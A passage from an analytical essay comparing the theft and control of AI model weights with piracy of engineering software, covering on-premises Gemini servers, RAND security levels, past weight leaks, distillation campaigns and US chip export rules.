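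Google has also tried a cryptographic barrier between two parties with secrets to protect. *Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks* (Abdullahi, August 2026) reported a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite meant to keep both the test questions and the model's weights confidential. The test is some evidence that the method is practical between parties who want it to work, but it doesn't show that the barrier would survive an attacker who owned the hardware.

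Even perfect encryption would not stop the ministry from using the model. It could keep the server running without ever trying to read the weights, and using the model may be all it wants. Google's options depend on when the server needs a new key. If the server needs one from Google after every restart, or every few months, the ministry is like a SolidWorks customer whose yearly reactivation Dassault refuses, except that the ministry can't get around the refusal by patching the program. If everything needed for a restart is on site, the ministry is closer to a plant with a perpetual Siemens licence. Driggers did not explain how an air-gapped server gets Gemini back into memory after a power cut, so it is unclear which comparison fits his product.

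### How a state could get the weights

A thief who breaks into the AI company itself may never face the protections on a customer's server. The usual starting point for judging that risk is a 2024 report by RAND, an American research institute, in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues matched five levels of attacker with five security levels. Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct attack vectors in it.

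| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

The group accused of stealing from Arrow Tech was a few men who rented servers and targeted a small company, so it probably belongs in the lower half of this scale. AI companies have to expect much more capable attackers. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, first published in May 2026, assumes attackers with a state's infrastructure and expertise years ahead of anything public. It describes SL5 as a level of security that could "plausibly" thwart them. The requirements were still new in 2026, so probably no company had met them all. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tightened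 the security of its model weights in May 2025 but said those protections did not cover attacks by states that target it specifically.

A state may also find it easier to recruit or deceive someone who has access than to break in. Cadence's sales staff and Jonathan Soong, who sold flight-control software to a Chinese university, had the authority to approve customers and approved ones they should have refused.

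AI companies have an advantage over CAD vendors, because they can choose a small number of customers for on-premises copies and inspect each of them. A CAD vendor sells through many resellers to anyone who needs to draw a part. But Google has already put other companies between itself and the user. Driggers wants to sell in smaller countries where Google has no data centre, and a front company would be harder to notice there. Dalkos, the Russian equipment supplier, described getting activation keys for machine tools through a buyer in a neighbouring country. A Gemini server might follow the same route, and its final owner could then use the model, though perhaps without a readable copy of the weights.

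Model weights have leaked from approved recipients before. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online, about a week after the company began giving it to selected researchers. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. These leaks show that approving each recipient is not enough if one of them can copy the file. They don't show whether confidential computing would have prevented the copying, because the recipients in both cases apparently had readable files.

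There seems to be no public case of a state stealing a leading closed model. In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, warned about distillation, in which a developer collects another model's answers and trains its own model on them, without access to the other model's weights. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), six Chinese AI companies had used distillation on a large scale to extract abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

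The companies may have chosen distillation because stealing weights is too hard, or because the models' answers were good enough and much cheaper to get. Someone may also have stolen weights without being noticed, or the victim may have kept quiet. The lack of a known case is weak evidence that weights are safe, just as a lack of reports from an air-gapped design bureau is weak evidence that it has removed its cracked software.

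### The six levers applied to weights

The vendor's six levers would work differently against a ministry with a locked server and a state with readable weights.

| Lever | Ministry with a locked server | State with readable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Technical check | Binds while the hardware protection holds, but ends use only if the keys expire | Does not bind, because the file has no check in it |
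| Online account | Binds only if the server must contact the vendor | Does not bind |
| Updates | The vendor can withhold new versions, but the old one keeps working | The state must steal each new version or improve the old one itself |
| Technical support | Binds when a sealed server fails and only the vendor can repair it | Hardly binds, because the state's own engineers can run the model |
| Courts | Bind only if the ministry has something to lose abroad | Do not bind the state, but may reach helpers who travel |
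| Export rules | Can stop new servers, keys and repairs | Cannot stop use of the file, but may limit the supply of chips |

The precedent of pirated engineering software applies almost completely to stolen weights that are readable. Any control that the user's machine has to enforce no longer works, and the remaining controls can at most slow the state down.

The ministry is in a weaker position than a Russian factory with Siemens software. If the factory's licence server breaks down, it can hire someone to crack the program. The ministry will probably lose the model when its server fails, unless it can get past the encryption. Technical support, which Russian resellers found easy to replace, could matter more for a sealed AI server. To withhold support, the vendor would have to stop resellers from repairing machines or supplying keys for the ministry, and Siemens and Dassault apparently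 failed to control all of theirs.

### Chips and the age of a model

A CAD program runs on an office computer, but a leading AI model needs expensive chips that the United States restricts. This would hold back a small country or a criminal group, but it is a much weaker barrier for China. Driggers says that the full Gemini runs on eight chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), found that restricted Nvidia chips totaling more than 1.5 gigawatts had reached China. A server with eight H100-generation chips uses about 10 kilowatts, so that would be enough for roughly 150,000 servers. Many are presumably busy with other work, but a missile institute would need only one to run a copy of a stolen model.

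China's supply of advanced chips may also grow legally. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the US would refuse to license exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. The bureau now decides case by case.

Chips matter more when the state wants to run a model on a large scale, for example to serve millions of people or to keep thousands of copies working on research at once. Scale can also make a user easier to reach by legal means. NTIA, a US government agency that studied openly available weights, noted that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which matters for legal measures such as takedown requests. Such a request might stop a private company from running a stolen model in a rented data centre, but a state with its own data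 centres can ignore it.

The AI companies' better argument is that stolen models soon become outdated. The PLM Ural employee expected old Siemens software to run for another 10 to 15 years, and a factory that makes the same missile for a decade may not need anything newer. AI companies replace their leading models within months. A state that steals one model and then loses access to newer ones will soon have a worse model than its rivals can buy, so withholding updates would hurt it far more than it hurts most CAD pirates.

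How reassuring this is depends on what the state wants. One stolen model would help it keep up with American AI companies only for a while, but a few months may be enough to find flaws in an enemy's software before an attack. The model also keeps its abilities after better models appear, and the thief can retrain it, remove its safeguards or use its answers to train a successor.

A thief may also steal later models, much as sellers like Crack99 kept up with new versions of engineering programs. Someone who has broken into an AI company once may still have access when the next model is finished. A later RAND report warns of a more lasting loss, the theft of the techniques behind the weights. A company can keep its weights in one place and guard them, but the techniques are spread across code, documents, messages and what its staff know. A state that learned those techniques could build better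 models without stealing each one.

### A copy and a revocable service

In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created an export control specifically for the weights of certain advanced closed models. It applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed the control on weights on 19 November 2026. Sanctions and other export rules can still forbid a sale to a particular buyer.

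The rule that removed it also tightened control over rented computing power. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) said it wanted to bring remote access into line with existing controls on shipping the chips.

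The rule also covers later changes of use. If a data centre in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and then rents them to a Chinese company, it may need a licence even though nothing crosses a border. Data centres that were already serving such companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or they may lose access to future exports. The EU's ban on CAD software does not cover later use in this way.

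Customers who rent computing power are left with nothing when the operator closes their account, as with the building models that Russian developers kept in Autodesk's cloud. The rule gives operators a strong reason to close such accounts, because they will want more chips from Nvidia. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled in little more than two weeks after the rule took effect, AIAIAI.FYI reports. Chips already in China keep running, as do copies of AutoCAD installed on Russian computers.

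Data centres still have to find out who their customers are. The rule depends on what the supplier knows, and a Chinese military institute could rent chips through a company whose documents list a parent company in Singapore.

The rule would probably not stop anyone from running stolen weights. It applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure in which one H100 chip scores about 15,800. The threshold equals about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers, and a single copy of Gemini needs one server. A state would also be unwise to load stolen weights onto a foreign company's machines, where the operator or its government might find them. The rule could matter if the state wanted to run thousands of copies and lacked enough chips at home.

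AI companies that sell answers through an API have the same kind of control as the data centres. They can watch for suspicious use and close accounts, whereas NTIA notes that running a model locally limits the ability to monitor it. The distillation campaigns showed that people can still copy some of a model's ability through an API, and nobody can revoke a model trained on the answers. But a distilled model usually has only part of the original's ability, and its makers have to keep finding new accounts to improve it.

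Customers can see how much power this gives the vendor and its government. In July, Adshead (2026) wrote in *Data dive* that the US had shown it could use an AI "kill switch" while the EU and the UK were introducing measures to reduce their dependence on foreign technology. Large Russian firms kept their designers offline partly because they feared the same thing from Western software vendors. A European ministry that asks for a copy of Gemini it can run without Google may have no hostile intentions.

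If Google gives that ministry a year of independence, the ministry can also refuse a demand to stop during that year. An AI company that wants to keep some control over on-premises copies would therefore have to make the copies' keys expire and decide how soon for each customer. Shorter periods make the most sense where a government might seize the server, but customers in those countries may also be the least willing to accept them.
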